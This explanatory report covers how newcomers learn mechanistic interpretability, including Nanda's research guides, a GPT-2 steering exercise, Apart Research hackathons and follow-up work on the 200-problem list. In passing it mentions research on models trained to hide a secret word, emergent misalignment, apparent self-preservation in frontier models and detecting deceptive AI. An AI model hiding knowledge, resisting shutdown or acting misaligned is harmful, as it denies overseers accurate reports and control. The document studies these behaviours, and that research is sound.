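But the ability to spot subtle illusions, where a result doesn't actually support the claim, is hard to postpone, even though Nanda lists it as slow to learn. He considers interpreting a single experiment an otherwise fast skill. He advises treating every result as false until it survives a serious attempt to refute it, and being especially suspicious of exciting ones. Before testing a hypothesis, he wants the reader to set a five-minute timer and list the ways it could be wrong. This helps only with errors a beginner can think of, which is one reason he says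 finding a mentor should be a major priority. He suggests emailing papers' first authors, who have more time than famous researchers.

### When to give up

The guide gives specific rules for when to abandon an approach or a project. In a mini-project, two hours without learning anything is a reason to try another approach, and after two or three dead ends it's fine to pick another problem. In a full project, the limits are five hours before trying another approach and two days before seriously considering another project. Before running an experiment of more than 30 minutes, newcomers should ask whether there is a faster way to get the information.

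Under these rules, progress means learning something, so an experiment that refutes the researcher's hypothesis counts, while a day spent polishing a plot might not. Nanda also warns against the opposite mistake of switching so often that one never learns how to get unstuck. To get unstuck, he recommends looking at raw data (such as the model's outputs or examples from the dataset), changing the prompt, or trying another technique.

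Someone who follows this advice will abandon most of what they start, and much of it will never become public, so counting publications misses a large part of the work people do by following these guides. A beginner with no write-up after two months may be doing what Nanda recommends.

### Language models as tutor, critic and programmer

Nanda thinks beginners who don't use language models regularly are missing out, because they often do better than novices even when they can't match experts. His main concern is that a model may flatter a student who asks whether their explanation of activation patching is right. He suggests pretending that someone else wrote the explanation and asking for brutally honest feedback, so that criticism is the agreeable response. Other checks are to ask several models the same question, or to give one model's answer to another and ask for its flaws.

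His advice on coding with AI depends on the purpose. During ARENA exercises, students should use a chatbot only as a tutor and not copy its code. In research, he thinks it is a mistake not to make language models a core part of the work, but he prefers tools that make the generated code easy to read. If an AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, the researcher should rewrite it by hand before publishing, in case it contains an unnoticed bug.

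In September 2025 Nanda expected that his advice on using language models to learn would soon be out of date. Five months later McDougall suggested that students skip some ARENA exercises, which shows how quickly opinions were changing. Skipping exercises also carries a risk that neither of them can rule out yet, because a student who has never written a patching experiment may not recognise a broken one.

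### The suggested starter projects

The projects in Nanda's first group each replicate a study and extend it. One project starts from a study that found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. The student looks for the same direction in a newer model, which is fairly easy because the original data still work. Applying the method to a concept other than refusal is harder because the student must build a new dataset.

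In a second replication, the student trains linear probes on a more modern model to classify statements as true or false, then tests them in other settings to try to make them fail. A probe can score well by detecting something that happens to correlate with truth in its training data, so this is good practice in doubting a positive result. A third extends *Thought Anchors*, a study of which steps in a model's written reasoning most affect its answer. One of its methods, regenerating part of the reasoning to see how the rest changes, doesn't require access to the model's activations.

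The other projects begin with something odd or interesting and no fixed hypothesis. Students can try as many methods as possible to extract a secret word from models trained to hide one, and can check their result against a right answer, as in the puzzle series. They can also explore models with "emergent misalignment", which behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Or they can use attribution graphs on the website Neuronpedia to guess how a small Google model, Gemma 2B, produces an answer, and then test the guess by changing the prompt.

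Nanda advises beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power or build on highly technical papers. When a reader asked how to tell whether a question was novel, he recommended "just not caring" at first and learning how to do anything at all.

### Making GPT-2 happier

One exercise in the 2025 guide can be done in an afternoon and shows why baselines matter. The newcomer tries to make a language model's output happier by steering it, which means adding a vector to the model's activations.

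The student first asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. They run each through GPT-2 Small and save the residual stream at a middle layer, leaving out the first token, whose activations are often abnormally large. If hᵢ is the average of the saved vectors for prompt i, the steering vector is

v = (1/32) Σ hᵢ (happy prompts) − (1/32) Σ hᵢ (sad prompts)

Whatever the two groups share, such as being in English, roughly cancels. What remains is whatever differs between them on average. The student then gives the model new prompts and, at the same layer, replaces each residual stream vector h with

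h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Nanda tells readers to try many values, because nothing happens if α is too small and the text turns to nonsense if it is too large. Finally, a language model scores the outputs for happiness, and the scores go up if the exercise works.

A higher score doesn't yet show that v represents happiness, because adding any large vector disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone might change the scores. To test for this, a newcomer can use a baseline that adds a random vector of the same length as v at the same layer, with the same values of α. Nanda shows why this baseline is needed with the example of RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Its developers thought it relied on a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that a random vector worked just as well, because the vector only had to be large enough to break the model.

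Suppose the average happiness score is 4.8 out of 10 without steering, 7.1 with v, and 4.9 across twenty random vectors (these numbers are invented). Then the direction of v matters, not just its size. If the random vectors also averaged 7, the result would be very weak evidence of this. Choosing the best α for v but a single arbitrary α for the random vectors would make the comparison unfair. This is a version of a mistake Nanda warns about, which is tuning your own method more carefully than the baseline.

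Comparing v with a random vector can't rule out every other explanation. If all the happy prompts ended in exclamation marks and none of the sad ones did, v would partly represent exclamation marks, and the scorer might score them as joy. To check, the student could write a second set of happy and sad prompts that match in punctuation and topic, and see whether the new vector has the same effect.

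To support a claim that steering is *useful*, Nanda says, a steering vector should beat changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot. GPT-2 Small doesn't follow such instructions, so the student can put a cheerful sentence before each prompt instead. If that raises the score to 7.6, the student may still learn something from v about how the model represents mood, but adding the sentence is a better way to make the text happier.

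In McDougall's 2026 exercises on emergent misalignment, students receive a steering experiment that has already failed and have to find out what went wrong inside the model.

### What changed between 2022 and 2025

In both his 2022 and 2025 guides, Nanda tells newcomers to write code early, start by extending someone else's work, expect failure, and look for simple explanations. The 2025 guide is stricter about when to stop studying, replacing the earlier guide's test for each step with a deadline. The deadline suits people who would otherwise keep preparing, though some will reach it with gaps that a test would have revealed.

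Newer guides recommend larger and more capable models. In 2022 Nanda suggested using anything from a one-layer transformer to a model with about 2 billion parameters, and called models with 6 or 7 billion parameters "a pain". In 2025 his default was Qwen3, a family of open models in many sizes that can answer directly or reason first. He recommended the TransformerLens library for models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Another library, nnsight, gave users access to a hosted model with 405 billion parameters.

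The essential techniques now included probes and sparse autoencoders as well as activation patching, and Nanda told readers to begin many investigations by talking to the model. That was enough for one project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in frontier models. In 2022 a typical beginner project was to find the circuit for a narrow task. By 2025 he no longer recommended algorithmic toy models, and most of his starter projects concerned behaviour such as refusal, hidden knowledge or misleading reasoning.

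This reflects a change in his goals for the field. He had given up on completely reverse engineering a model and now wanted partial understanding that would be useful for safety. On 1 December 2025 he added links to newer posts about this "pragmatic" approach, but in mid-2026 the guide still listed 2 September 2025 as its last update. ARENA made the more substantial revision in 2026 by adding new exercises, several of which turn his suggested projects into guided replications.

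The course from MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers interpretability and evaluations of AI systems in one week of readings, including work from 2026. One goal is for students to be able to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. Nanda would probably tell an aspiring researcher to write some code as well, but his guides spend much less time on whether the field's methods can do what people hope.

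## How does an interpretability hackathon work?

Nanda advises newcomers in his guides to start research early, and a hackathon gives them a deadline. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that runs research weekends and supports some participants afterwards, held its first interpretability hackathon from 11 to 13 November 2022. Nanda did not publish his problem list until about six weeks later, so teams worked on their own ideas or chose one from a shorter list that Apart provided.

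### The first weekend

Anyone could join, including people who couldn't program. Participants worked alone or in teams of up to six, either online or at sites in London, Paris, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. At the previous hackathon, the organisers had used GatherTown, a virtual space where people move around as avatars. Esben Kran, a co-founder of Apart, found that it worked poorly for questions and answers, so he moved the opening talk, the search for teammates and the help desk to the chat service Discord.

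The schedule, in Central European Time, was as follows.

1. Friday, 6 pm: the organisers introduced the event and the starter code. Nanda gave a talk on interpreting transformers with EasyTransformer (now TransformerLens).
2. Friday, 7:30 pm: teams began work.
3. Sunday, 2 pm: each team handed in a PDF report that discussed its findings in the context of AI safety, and participants began rating the reports.
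4. Sunday, 6 pm: the organisers announced the winners.

Teams had about 42 hours, including two nights, between the start of work and the deadline, rather than the full 48. Participants in Apart's previous hackathon worked for 17 hours on average, and at that rate a team of three would work about 50 hours in total. Even an A-rated problem on Nanda's list should take at least a few days.

The starter code was meant to save some of this time. Alignment Jam, the series that included the event, offered templates so that teams could do research "instead of browsing Stack Overflow", a website where programmers look up answers. Apart Research keeps a set of these templates in a public code repository.

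Of the 147 people who signed up, about 70 submitted a report. They produced 25 entries, or roughly one for every three people.

### Judging

Participants rated one another's work. Each received five reports to rate in the four hours after the deadline, and only then could they choose others, which made it harder to rate only friends or attractive titles. They used five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What raters considered |
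|---|---|---|
| ML safety | 2 | How much the result helps with long-term alignment and understanding of neural networks |
| Interpretability | 1 | Whether it offers a new method or an important result in the field |
| Novelty | 1 | Whether the result is new and surprising |
| Generality | 1 | Whether the team tested its hypothesis on more than one or two prompts |
| Reproducibility | 1 | Whether others could easily rerun the work and get the same result |

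Safety made up a third of the total weight, which could change the order of two entries. For example, an entry that scored 5 for interpretability, 2 for safety and 4 for everything else would have a weighted average of 3.5. One that scored 3 for interpretability, 4 for safety and 4 for everything else would average 3.8 and rank higher.

Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* reports 217 ratings, nearly nine per entry. Each rating covered all five criteria. Nanda and Kran then chose the four winners, and the prizes totaled $2,200.

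The participants' scores were weak evidence of quality. Someone with five reports and four hours has at most 48 minutes for each, at the end of a tiring weekend, and a newcomer can't easily tell whether a result is new. Scores could also rest on very few ratings. At the next interpretability event, in January 2023, *TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kran, ElliotJDavies and h6, ranked first for both novelty and safety with four ratings, so one rater changing a score by one star would move the average by 0.25. Kran had judged the first event and was now a contestant, which is another reason not to read much into the rankings.

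### What a weekend allows

Nanda's published comments on the four winning entries are more informative than the scores. One entry was an automatic method for finding the shortest piece of text that still activates a neuron. Nanda called it "really awesome" and wanted to help turn it into a tool. But he pointed out that part of the procedure was "totally meaningless", a flaw that a supervisor would probably have caught on the first evening. In a GPT-2-style model, a neuron's activation at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens, so deleting or replacing later words can't change it.

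A second team spent the weekend studying backup heads in GPT-2 Small and found that they have backups of their own. Nanda thought this was the most exciting part, but the team hadn't explained how it happens. He asked whether one particular direction in the missing head's output triggers the backup, and whether the backup head starts to attend to different words.

The third winning entry was about ROME, a method for editing a single fact in a language model. After an edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome, just mentioning the Louvre could make the model answer "Rome" to an unrelated question. Nanda called this a "clever minimal example" of a gap in the original paper's measure of side effects. The team proposed a stricter measure but could only hypothesise at that point that it would reliably detect the problem.

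In the fourth project, a team looked for human concepts in a network that plays Connect Four. Nanda wrote that the team didn't seem to have made much progress, but he liked how original the idea was and thought it worth continuing. A prize at this event is therefore much better evidence that a judge found the idea promising than that the result is correct.

A weekend leaves little time to check whether a result is correct. Tuning a baseline fairly, repeating the experiment in a second model and searching the literature can each take longer than the original experiment. A team that gets its first clear result on Sunday morning has to choose between these checks and writing the report. Apart also seems to have had modest expectations, since its judging criteria included using more than one or two prompts and providing code that other people could rerun.

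Teams did run some extra checks that their existing code made easy. The backup heads team tried several kinds of ablation and got similar results, and the ROME team also tested ordinary fine-tuning (training the model further on the new fact). Teams could also build on someone else's experiment. One entry looked for indirect object identification in another version of GPT-2 Small, a project much like one that Nanda would soon put on his problem list with an A rating.

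Later participants ran into the same limits. One used a July hackathon to study how models continue sequences such as "1 2 3 4" and found components that several sequence tasks share, but described the work as "rushed and crude" and planned to continue it.

### Later events

Apart and its partners ran further interpretability weekends, and by 2026 another group was running one of its own.

| Date | Partner or organiser | Theme | Size, where known |
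|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 November 2022 | Apart, with Nanda | Interpretability in general | 25 entries |
| 20–23 January 2023 | Apart, with Nanda | Mechanistic interpretability | 15 entries |
| Spring 2023 | Apart | Interpretability | – |
| July 2023 | Apart | Interpretability | – |
| 1–2 June 2024 | Apart, PIBBSS and Simplex | Computational mechanics | – |
| 22–24 November 2024 | Apart and Goodfire | Finding and changing model features | – |
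| 30 May–1 June 2025 | Apart and Martian | Interpretability of routers | 15 attended in Toronto |
| 13–14 September 2025 | ARENA and Apart | Misalignment | 27 attended in London |
| 5–7 June 2026 (planned) | A Discord community | Mechanistic interpretability | – |

For the January 2023 event, Alignment Jam linked to Nanda's new problem list. Teams now needed at least two members, and submissions stayed open for about 59 hours, until early Monday.

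Organisers also gave participants more help choosing a question. Computational mechanics is a theory of what a system must keep track of to predict its input, and few newcomers could be expected to devise a project in it at short notice. *Computational Mechanics Hackathon June 1 and 2* therefore directed them to a set of "Shovel Ready Problems" and offered online office hours on both days. Teams submitted a report and a video of up to ten minutes, then presented their work the following Wednesday.

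Martian works on routers, systems that choose which language model should answer a given prompt. Apart held brainstorming sessions in the week before this event, so people could arrive on Saturday with an idea and a team. Trajectory Labs' *Apart x Martian Mechanistic Router Interpretability Hackathon*, the announcement for the Toronto site, strongly recommended signing up early enough to attend these sessions. In 2022, participants were welcome even if they stayed only a few hours, but this time Apart Research expected those at the San Francisco site to stay for the whole weekend.

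The event with ARENA was shorter, running from noon to 6 pm on two days. Teams could start from sample notebooks. Each team received $400 of computing credit, which it had to claim by Friday because the provider didn't process requests over the weekend.

A different organiser ran the 2026 event, *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4*. It offered no prizes and ranked entries by itch.io's standard voting system, with no expert panel. Apart Research had largely moved on to other subjects. The six events in its *Apart Sprints* from October 2025 to April 2026 covered forecasting, defensive technology, manipulation, governance, AI control and biosecurity.

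In a 2025 reply to questions about its funding, Apart Research said it had focused on interpretability early on because of a former research director's interests, and that its real aim was to explore neglected areas. In a funding application that year, it listed "diminishing returns on novelty" from hackathons among its risks. The format was still growing, however. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a 2026 event on AI safety in general, with 17 local sites, 216 submissions and the same 48 hours to write a report.

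### How the tools changed the projects

At the first event, the starter library, EasyTransformer, gave teams direct access to the activations of GPT-2-style models. Several entries used such models, for example to look for induction heads or study backup heads. Others had little to do with the library and examined the speech recognition model Whisper, image classifiers and agents that play Atari games.

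By January, two months later, teams had more tools to build on. One team extended Nanda's interactive version of Neuroscope to show an entire layer. Kran and his teammates used a method that turns a short program into transformer weights. This gave them a network whose procedure they already knew, which they could compare with networks trained on data.

In November 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire supplied hackathon teams with software that gave access to features a sparse autoencoder had already extracted from a language model. Teams could therefore start with these features instead of the raw activations that earlier teams had started with. *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon*, an announcement from AISIG, an AI safety group in Groningen, lists three kinds of project, which are studying features and the effects of changing them, building tools, and making visualizations. *Reprogramming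 AI Models Hackathon@EPFL*, for the Lausanne site, advertises free access to powerful models.

One team at this event, whose work appears in *Apart Hackathon* (2024), asked whether the features could separate adversarial prompts from safe ones. Without Goodfire's software, the team would first have had to train a sparse autoencoder or find another source of features, which could easily have taken the whole weekend.

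This head start makes a team depend on work it has no time to check. If Goodfire's software gives a feature a misleading description, a classifier that uses the feature may still perform well even though the team's explanation of the classifier is wrong. Ready-made features also make it easier to ask what one can do with a model's representations than how the model computes them.

By 2025 teams could work with much larger models as well. Martian's *Research Highlight* describes a project by Efstathios Siatras and Man Kit Chan, who fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to recognise unsafe prompts, then examined its neurons and layers. In 2022 Nanda had warned beginners against using even slightly smaller models.

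These changes came partly from better tools and partly from partners, who influenced the choice of subject. Apart Research tells potential partners that they can commission a hackathon on a topic they care about, and gives testing Goodfire's tools as an example. A shift towards features at a Goodfire event is therefore partly due to Goodfire's role in organising it.

### After the weekend

Most projects end with the report. Apart invites the people behind the most promising ones to continue in two further stages:

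- The Studio lasts four to six weeks. Participants develop a weekend idea into a proposal for a larger research project.
- The Fellowship lasts four to six months. Fellows carry out the project and try to publish it, with computing resources, mentoring and someone to manage the project.

In 2023 successful teams went straight from the hackathon to the Fellowship. Apart added the Studio in late 2024 to make the process more efficient, since a few weeks of work can reveal a weak idea before anyone spends months on it. The Studio and Fellowship take up most of Apart's working hours and give teams time for the baselines, replications and reading that don't fit into a weekend.

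Apart calls dropping people after a hackathon or the Studio "a feature". It wants many people to try research, but it would rather spend its limited staff time on the strongest projects than take everyone through all three stages. People who stop after the weekend still have some research experience and a report they can show. Nanda similarly advises treating early projects as disposable, but in his guide the researcher decides when to stop, while here Apart also decides whom to support.

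The argument for dropping most projects is strong if a weekend's work is a good guide to what someone could do in six months. A weekend probably reveals who can program quickly and finish something, but it is less likely to reveal skills that take longer to show, such as choosing a good question or noticing a subtle flaw in one's own result. Someone who picks an unlucky problem may also look worse than an equally able person whose first idea works. Apart can assess the people it selects for longer in the Studio, but someone it wrongly rejects gets another chance only by entering another hackathon.

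EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online community, described its Summer of Open AI Research as "hackathon-style", but it first gathered projects from established researchers for newcomers to join.

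## What became of the problems on the 2022 list?

Readers of Nanda's posts had no way to see who was working on which problem. Jay Bailey made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* in March 2023 partly to fix this. It has an "Existing Work" column for completed posts, papers and other documents, and a "Currently Working On" column for people who have started or want to start. Anyone could propose an entry in a comment for Bailey to approve. Kunvar's Coda version has the same two columns, but people updated it separately.

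The table combines the spreadsheet's entries for problems 1.1 to 4.4 with the entries for the whole list in *Card View for COP*.

| Category | Problems | Finished work | Claimed, nothing finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 6 | 6 |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | 2 | 5 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 0 | 0 |
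| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | 3 | 0 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned features | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **339** | **22** | **15** |

About one problem in fifteen has an entry for finished work, and easier problems are more likely to have one. Among the problems with single-letter ratings in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 10 of the 64 rated A have finished work, compared with 9 of the 169 rated B, 3 of the 91 rated C and none of the 15 rated D. The seven algorithmic tasks under the heading "Beginner problems" have the highest rate, with finished work for four. But none of the 25 A-rated problems on learned features has any. One possible reason is that people who spend an afternoon on such a problem, for example looking for neurons that respond to "bat", rarely publish a write-up that others could link to.

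Problems near the start of the list also have more entries. The Coda version alone lists finished work for 9 of the first 98 problems and for only 4 of the other 241. Readers may have started at the top and stopped when they found something they liked. But the first 98 also include all the algorithmic problems, which may be easier to finish.

The spreadsheet row for problem 3.3 is too muddled to count. The problem is to work out how a small network without attention does modular addition, but the links in the row are about finding the largest number in a list and belong with problem 3.5. The row also has the name Bart Bussmann and the date 16 May 2023, but it doesn't show whether Bussmann finished anything. The Coda version has no entry for the problem.

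### How far to trust the count

The total of 22 is a minimum, and the true number is probably higher. For the first 98 problems, the spreadsheet has 18 entries for finished work, including all 9 from the Coda version. If the Coda version also omits half of the finished work on later problems, the total would be about 26.

Both versions depend on people to report the work, and people gradually stopped doing so. The newest paper in the spreadsheet dates from May 2024, and the latest date in the Coda version is 18 April 2024. Newcomers were still adding their names to the spreadsheet in May 2025. One of them signed up for five-digit addition in April 2025, although the spreadsheet already included an explanation of it from October 2023.

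A blank is therefore very weak evidence that nobody worked on a problem. Problems 2.23 and 2.24 are about what negative name movers do outside the IOI task and why a model sometimes compensates for an ablated head. Both entries are blank, although McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' work on copy suppression and the later studies of self-repair address them directly. Problem 3.27 is to find cases where direct logit attribution, a method that measures each component's direct contribution to the output, is badly misleading. Its entry is also blank, but one of Janiak's posts is called *An adversarial example for Direct Logit Attribution*. The entry for the sorting problem links to a code repository under the account name MatthewBaggins but omits Qi and Zhong's analysis.

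Some of the work listed as finished may also solve only part of its problem. A student's course project at Yale is listed as existing work on modular subtraction, with a note that it may be a partial solution. Another entry, for the problem of training one network on several tasks, lists a paper that "may tackle" it. The same web page on addition is listed under two problems, so 22 solved problems would not mean 22 separate pieces of work even if every solution were complete.

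A claim with no finished work is just as hard to interpret. Of the 15 problems with such claims, Kunvar claimed four, all on superposition, within five days in the spring of 2023. This looks more like trying out several related questions, which is close to what Nanda recommended, than abandoning four projects. Another claim, on how a one-layer model attends to the previous token, links to a code repository, so that person did at least some work.

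### What people produced

The 18 finished entries in the first part of Bailey's spreadsheet vary a lot in how formal they are:

- Five include a research paper posted as a preprint. The spreadsheet doesn't show which of these passed peer review.
- Five are forum posts or web articles.
- One is a hackathon report.
- Seven are informal documents, notebooks, code or coursework.

More than a third of the entries, then, are work that few people would come across without the spreadsheet. These entries may still be correct, but a reader who wants to rely on one has to check it without help from reviewers or, in most cases, from public comments.

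Ten of the 18 entries concern small networks trained on algorithmic tasks such as sorting or addition, two concern toy models of superposition, and five concern pretrained language models. The last is a conceptual post, listed for a problem about a network trained on the board game Othello. Algorithmic problems make up a far larger share of these entries than of the list itself, where they are a minority.

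Problem 2.37 asks how language models add two-digit numbers, and Nanda put it under "Studying larger models". The work recorded for it is instead on toy models. It consists of an explanation of addition in small purpose-built networks and two posts about a toy network that subtracts. These may well be good studies of arithmetic, but they leave open how a pretrained language model adds.

The most unusual entry is about a network that finds the largest number in a list. Few beginner projects aim for formal proof, but this one has a link to the beginnings of a formal treatment in Coq, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. It also has a notebook dated July 2023.

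### A circuit for Python docstrings

The clearest case of work that began from the list is *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023), which is missing from both versions of the list. Heimersheim and Janiak say the list inspired their search for a task. Problem 1.13 is to find something that a model can do but a model with one fewer layer can't, and then to find the circuit responsible. They compared a four-layer toy language model with a three-layer one on Python code and looked for text where the larger model did much better.

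The best example they found was in docstrings, the notes that describe what a Python function does. Suppose a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last. Its docstring describes them one per line, and each line begins with ":param". After the lines for load and size, the next ":param" should be followed by "files". The four-layer model got this right about 75% of the time.

At least three procedures would give the right answer. The model could find the argument that followed "size" in the definition, count lines and pick the third argument, or rule out names that had already occurred twice. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that it used both of the first two to some degree. To isolate the first, they added extra names to the definition so that the other two would fail. Accuracy fell to 56%, and the right name's logit was on average only 0.5 above the highest logit of any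 wrong name. A difference of 0.5 makes the right name about 1.65 times as probable as the wrong one, by the formula from the Mary and John example.

They then used activation patching on batches of 50 prompts with random argument names. They changed the correct answer, the other names in the definition, or the names in the docstring, and copied the resulting activations into a normal run to see where performance dropped. In the example, the circuit works roughly like this:

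1. In the definition, two heads carry information about "size" forwards, first to the comma after it and then to "files". The position of "files" now holds a record of which name came before it.
2. In the docstring, an induction head at the third ":param" looks back to the name that followed the previous ":param", which is "size", and copies that information forwards.
3. In the last layer, two heads at the third ":param" use both pieces of information to attend to "files" and copy it to the output.

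Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) both carries "size" to the comma in step 1 and acts as the induction head in step 2. Heimersheim and Janiak tested this with short prompts that had the same token near the beginning and at the end, with a few words in between. If the repeated token was "param", the head attended to the word after the first "param", as an induction head should. If it was a comma, the head mostly attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", the head seemed inactive.

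This was a problem for anyone hoping to give each head a single label. The circuit is also incomplete, since it recovers at most half of the model's performance. And it doesn't explain the gap between the two models, which was the point of problem 1.13. It needs only three steps of composition, so three layers should have been enough. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLPs could do the task, and concluded that the four-layer model's advantage was probably a coincidence.

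Other people could still build on the circuit. AutoCircuit, a software library for finding circuits automatically, includes it as a reference. According to the library's page *Docstring official*, the original post left some token positions unspecified, so the library's author had to include every position in the relevant range. A follow-up on head 1.4, which Janiak lists as *Polysemantic Attention Head in a 4-Layer Transformer*, sorted about 5 million rows of attention patterns from 5,000 prompts and found many more behaviours than the original two.

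Heimersheim and Janiak did the project in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, under Nanda's supervision. Their success is good evidence that the list contained a productive question, but weak evidence of how someone without a supervisor would have done on it.

### A small decision transformer

Bloom and Colognese studied a decision transformer in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. This kind of model receives a target reward along with its observations and chooses actions that should earn about that much, so it should play badly when the target is low. Problem 8.8 is to apply circuit methods to such a network and see what they reveal. The Coda version of the list marks this problem as having existing work.

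In their task, an agent moves around a small grid towards a goal square while obstacles move at random. The agent gets a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, depending on how long it takes. Hitting a wall or an obstacle gives a reward of -1 and ends the game. Joseph Bloom first trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and saved games from throughout its training, so that they included both good and bad play. He then trained decision transformers of several sizes on these games and picked one with a single layer, two attention heads and one MLP. He also removed some standard components, which meant the score for each action could be split into a sum of contributions from the network's parts.

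The network learned three kinds of behaviour, depending on the target. At 0.9 it avoided obstacles and went to the goal, at 0 it avoided both, and at −1 it avoided only the goal. Ablating one head made it run into obstacles at 0.9. At −1, ablating the other head made it enter the goal when it approached from above, and ablating the MLP did the same when it approached from the left.

The most complete part of the explanation concerns a mistake in the set-up. The environment represents each square by numbers, including one for the type of object and one for its colour. Bloom fed these numbers in directly, so an obstacle (type 6) looked to the network like three quarters of a goal (type 8). For the square in front of the agent, the direct effect on its preference for moving forward over turning right is roughly

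0.27 × type − 0.742 × colour

| In front of the agent | Type | Colour | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | +0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | +1.42 |

This part of the network strongly discourages walking into walls, mildly encourages walking to the goal and has almost no effect on avoiding obstacles, so it makes sense that avoiding obstacles depends on one of the attention heads. The formula also helps explain why the network avoided walls even when its target was −1 and it could have lost by hitting one, and why earlier versions that learned to avoid obstacles also avoided the goal.

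Bloom called the work a proof of concept and practice, and didn't consider any of it rigorous evidence. He had adjusted the training settings to make the network as easy to interpret as possible, so other decision transformers may be harder to interpret. He hoped to continue with larger systems and to edit their behaviour. The Coda version lists no finished work on its other decision transformer problem, which is to train one to find the shortest path through a graph.

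Bloom writes that he started the project at Paul Colognese's suggestion, as his final piece of work for ARENA. Colognese may have had the list in mind, but the entry beside problem 8.8 can't show whether he did.

### A toy version of the Mary and John task

Neither version of the list has an entry for problem 3.18, the tiny-network version of indirect object identification. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2026), a workshop paper published more than three years after the list appeared, reports almost exactly the work the problem describes.

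Adhikari trained small models from scratch on sentences made of symbols. A two-layer model with one head did about as well as a model with several heads, mainly by using the first layer's output to influence where the second layer attended. GPT-2 Small uses 26 heads for the same task, so a network trained only on this task can do it with far fewer. The comparison Nanda asked for therefore showed that the toy model's solution is a poor guide to how complex the real model's circuit is.

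This paper may have come about independently of the list. It starts from Wang and colleagues' circuit, and someone who had read about that 26-head circuit but never seen problem 3.18 could easily wonder how small it could get. Neither version of the list includes later work that uses Adhikari's models, which is unsurprising given how recent the paper is.

### Solved after the list, or because of it?

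Many of Nanda's problems were natural next steps from well-known papers, so people would have solved some of them even without his list. The paper given here for the factual recall problem came out in April 2023, about four months after the list. Factual recall was already an active research topic, and work on the paper may well have begun before the list appeared.

The best evidence in individual cases is the authors' own account of how they chose their question, so the docstring circuit is a stronger example than the decision transformer. But even in that case, Nanda was supervising Heimersheim and Janiak, and he might have suggested the same search in conversation if there had been no list. A written list should make the most difference to people who can't have that conversation, but they are also less likely to publish an account of where their idea came from.

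Dated claims could also help. If someone put their name against a problem and published an answer six months later, we would at least know they had seen the list before publishing. Eight of the 18 finished problems in the first part of the spreadsheet also have an entry under "Currently Working On", but in none of the eight does the name on the claim match the name on the finished work. For problem 4.1, on dropout in toy models of superposition, Kunvar made the claim, but the results are listed under Lewis Smith's name. The lack of matches may understate the list's influence, since people who finish a project have a reason to move their entry from one column to the other.

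Estimating the effect of the whole list would require a comparison group. A researcher could collect questions that Nanda didn't list from the future-work sections of the papers he drew on, then ask experts who don't know which questions he listed to rate the difficulty of both sets. If people had answered far more of the listed questions than equally difficult unlisted ones by 2025, the list probably helped. The researcher would have to search equally thoroughly for answers to both sets and ignore the spreadsheet, which gives listed problems an unfair advantage. Importance would be harder to match than difficulty, because Nanda may have picked questions that other researchers also found unusually interesting.

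## What became of the hackathon projects?

Hackathon projects are easier to follow up than problems on a list, because each team hands in a dated report. Readers can compare that report with the team members' later papers to see which results came from the weekend and which took months.

### The first 25 entries

Apart Research counts 25 entries at its first interpretability hackathon, in November 2022, but its public list has only 24 titles. The table groups those 24 by the kind of model each team studied. The grouping is this report's own and is based on titles and short descriptions.

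| Kind of model | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic toy model | 3 | Finding the smallest number in a list, playing a one-armed bandit |
| Small pretrained model | 9 | Backup heads in GPT-2 Small, induction heads in an eight-layer model |
| Other | 6 | The speech model Whisper, image classifiers, a Connect Four player |
| Unclear from the title | 6 | "Interpretability at a glance" |

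The Connect Four network could also count as a toy model, but even if it and all six unclear entries were included, toy models would account for only 10 of the 24. By comparison, 10 of the 18 finished entries in the first part of Bailey's spreadsheet concern algorithmic toy models. The starter code probably explains much of this difference, because it made GPT-2 easy to use, while a team with its own toy task had to spend part of the weekend generating data and training a network.

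At least two entries, both prizewinners, led to later papers. Alex Foote's work on neurons led to two, and a study of the fact-editing method ROME led to one. Other entries may have led to papers too, because a later paper can have a new title and not mention the hackathon. In all three papers, the lead authors list Apart Research as their affiliation and Kran is a co-author, so it is hard to tell whether these ideas were better than the rest or their authors just had more help afterwards.

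Some teams wrote a blog post instead. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* lists eleven posts from Apart's hackathons on interpretability and other subjects. Four are announcements or round-ups of results. That is very few posts for a series in which one event had 25 entries, though the list is probably incomplete.

### From shorter examples to neuron graphs

People often try to learn what a neuron does by reading the texts that activate it most. These can be over 1,000 tokens long, and most of the tokens are irrelevant to the neuron. At the hackathon, Foote wrote a program that extracts the key sentence and removes words to find the shortest text that still activates the neuron about as strongly. The program then uses BERT, a language model that can fill in blanks, to swap each remaining word for likely alternatives, and checks how the neuron responds.

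One of his examples was a neuron in an eight-layer language model that seems to respond to the code for figures in scientific articles. These are four of the nine variants he showed:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| `.](bjc201156f1){#fig1` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1){#;` | 2.90 |
| `(bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.04 |
| `.](thumb){#fig1` | 0.03 |

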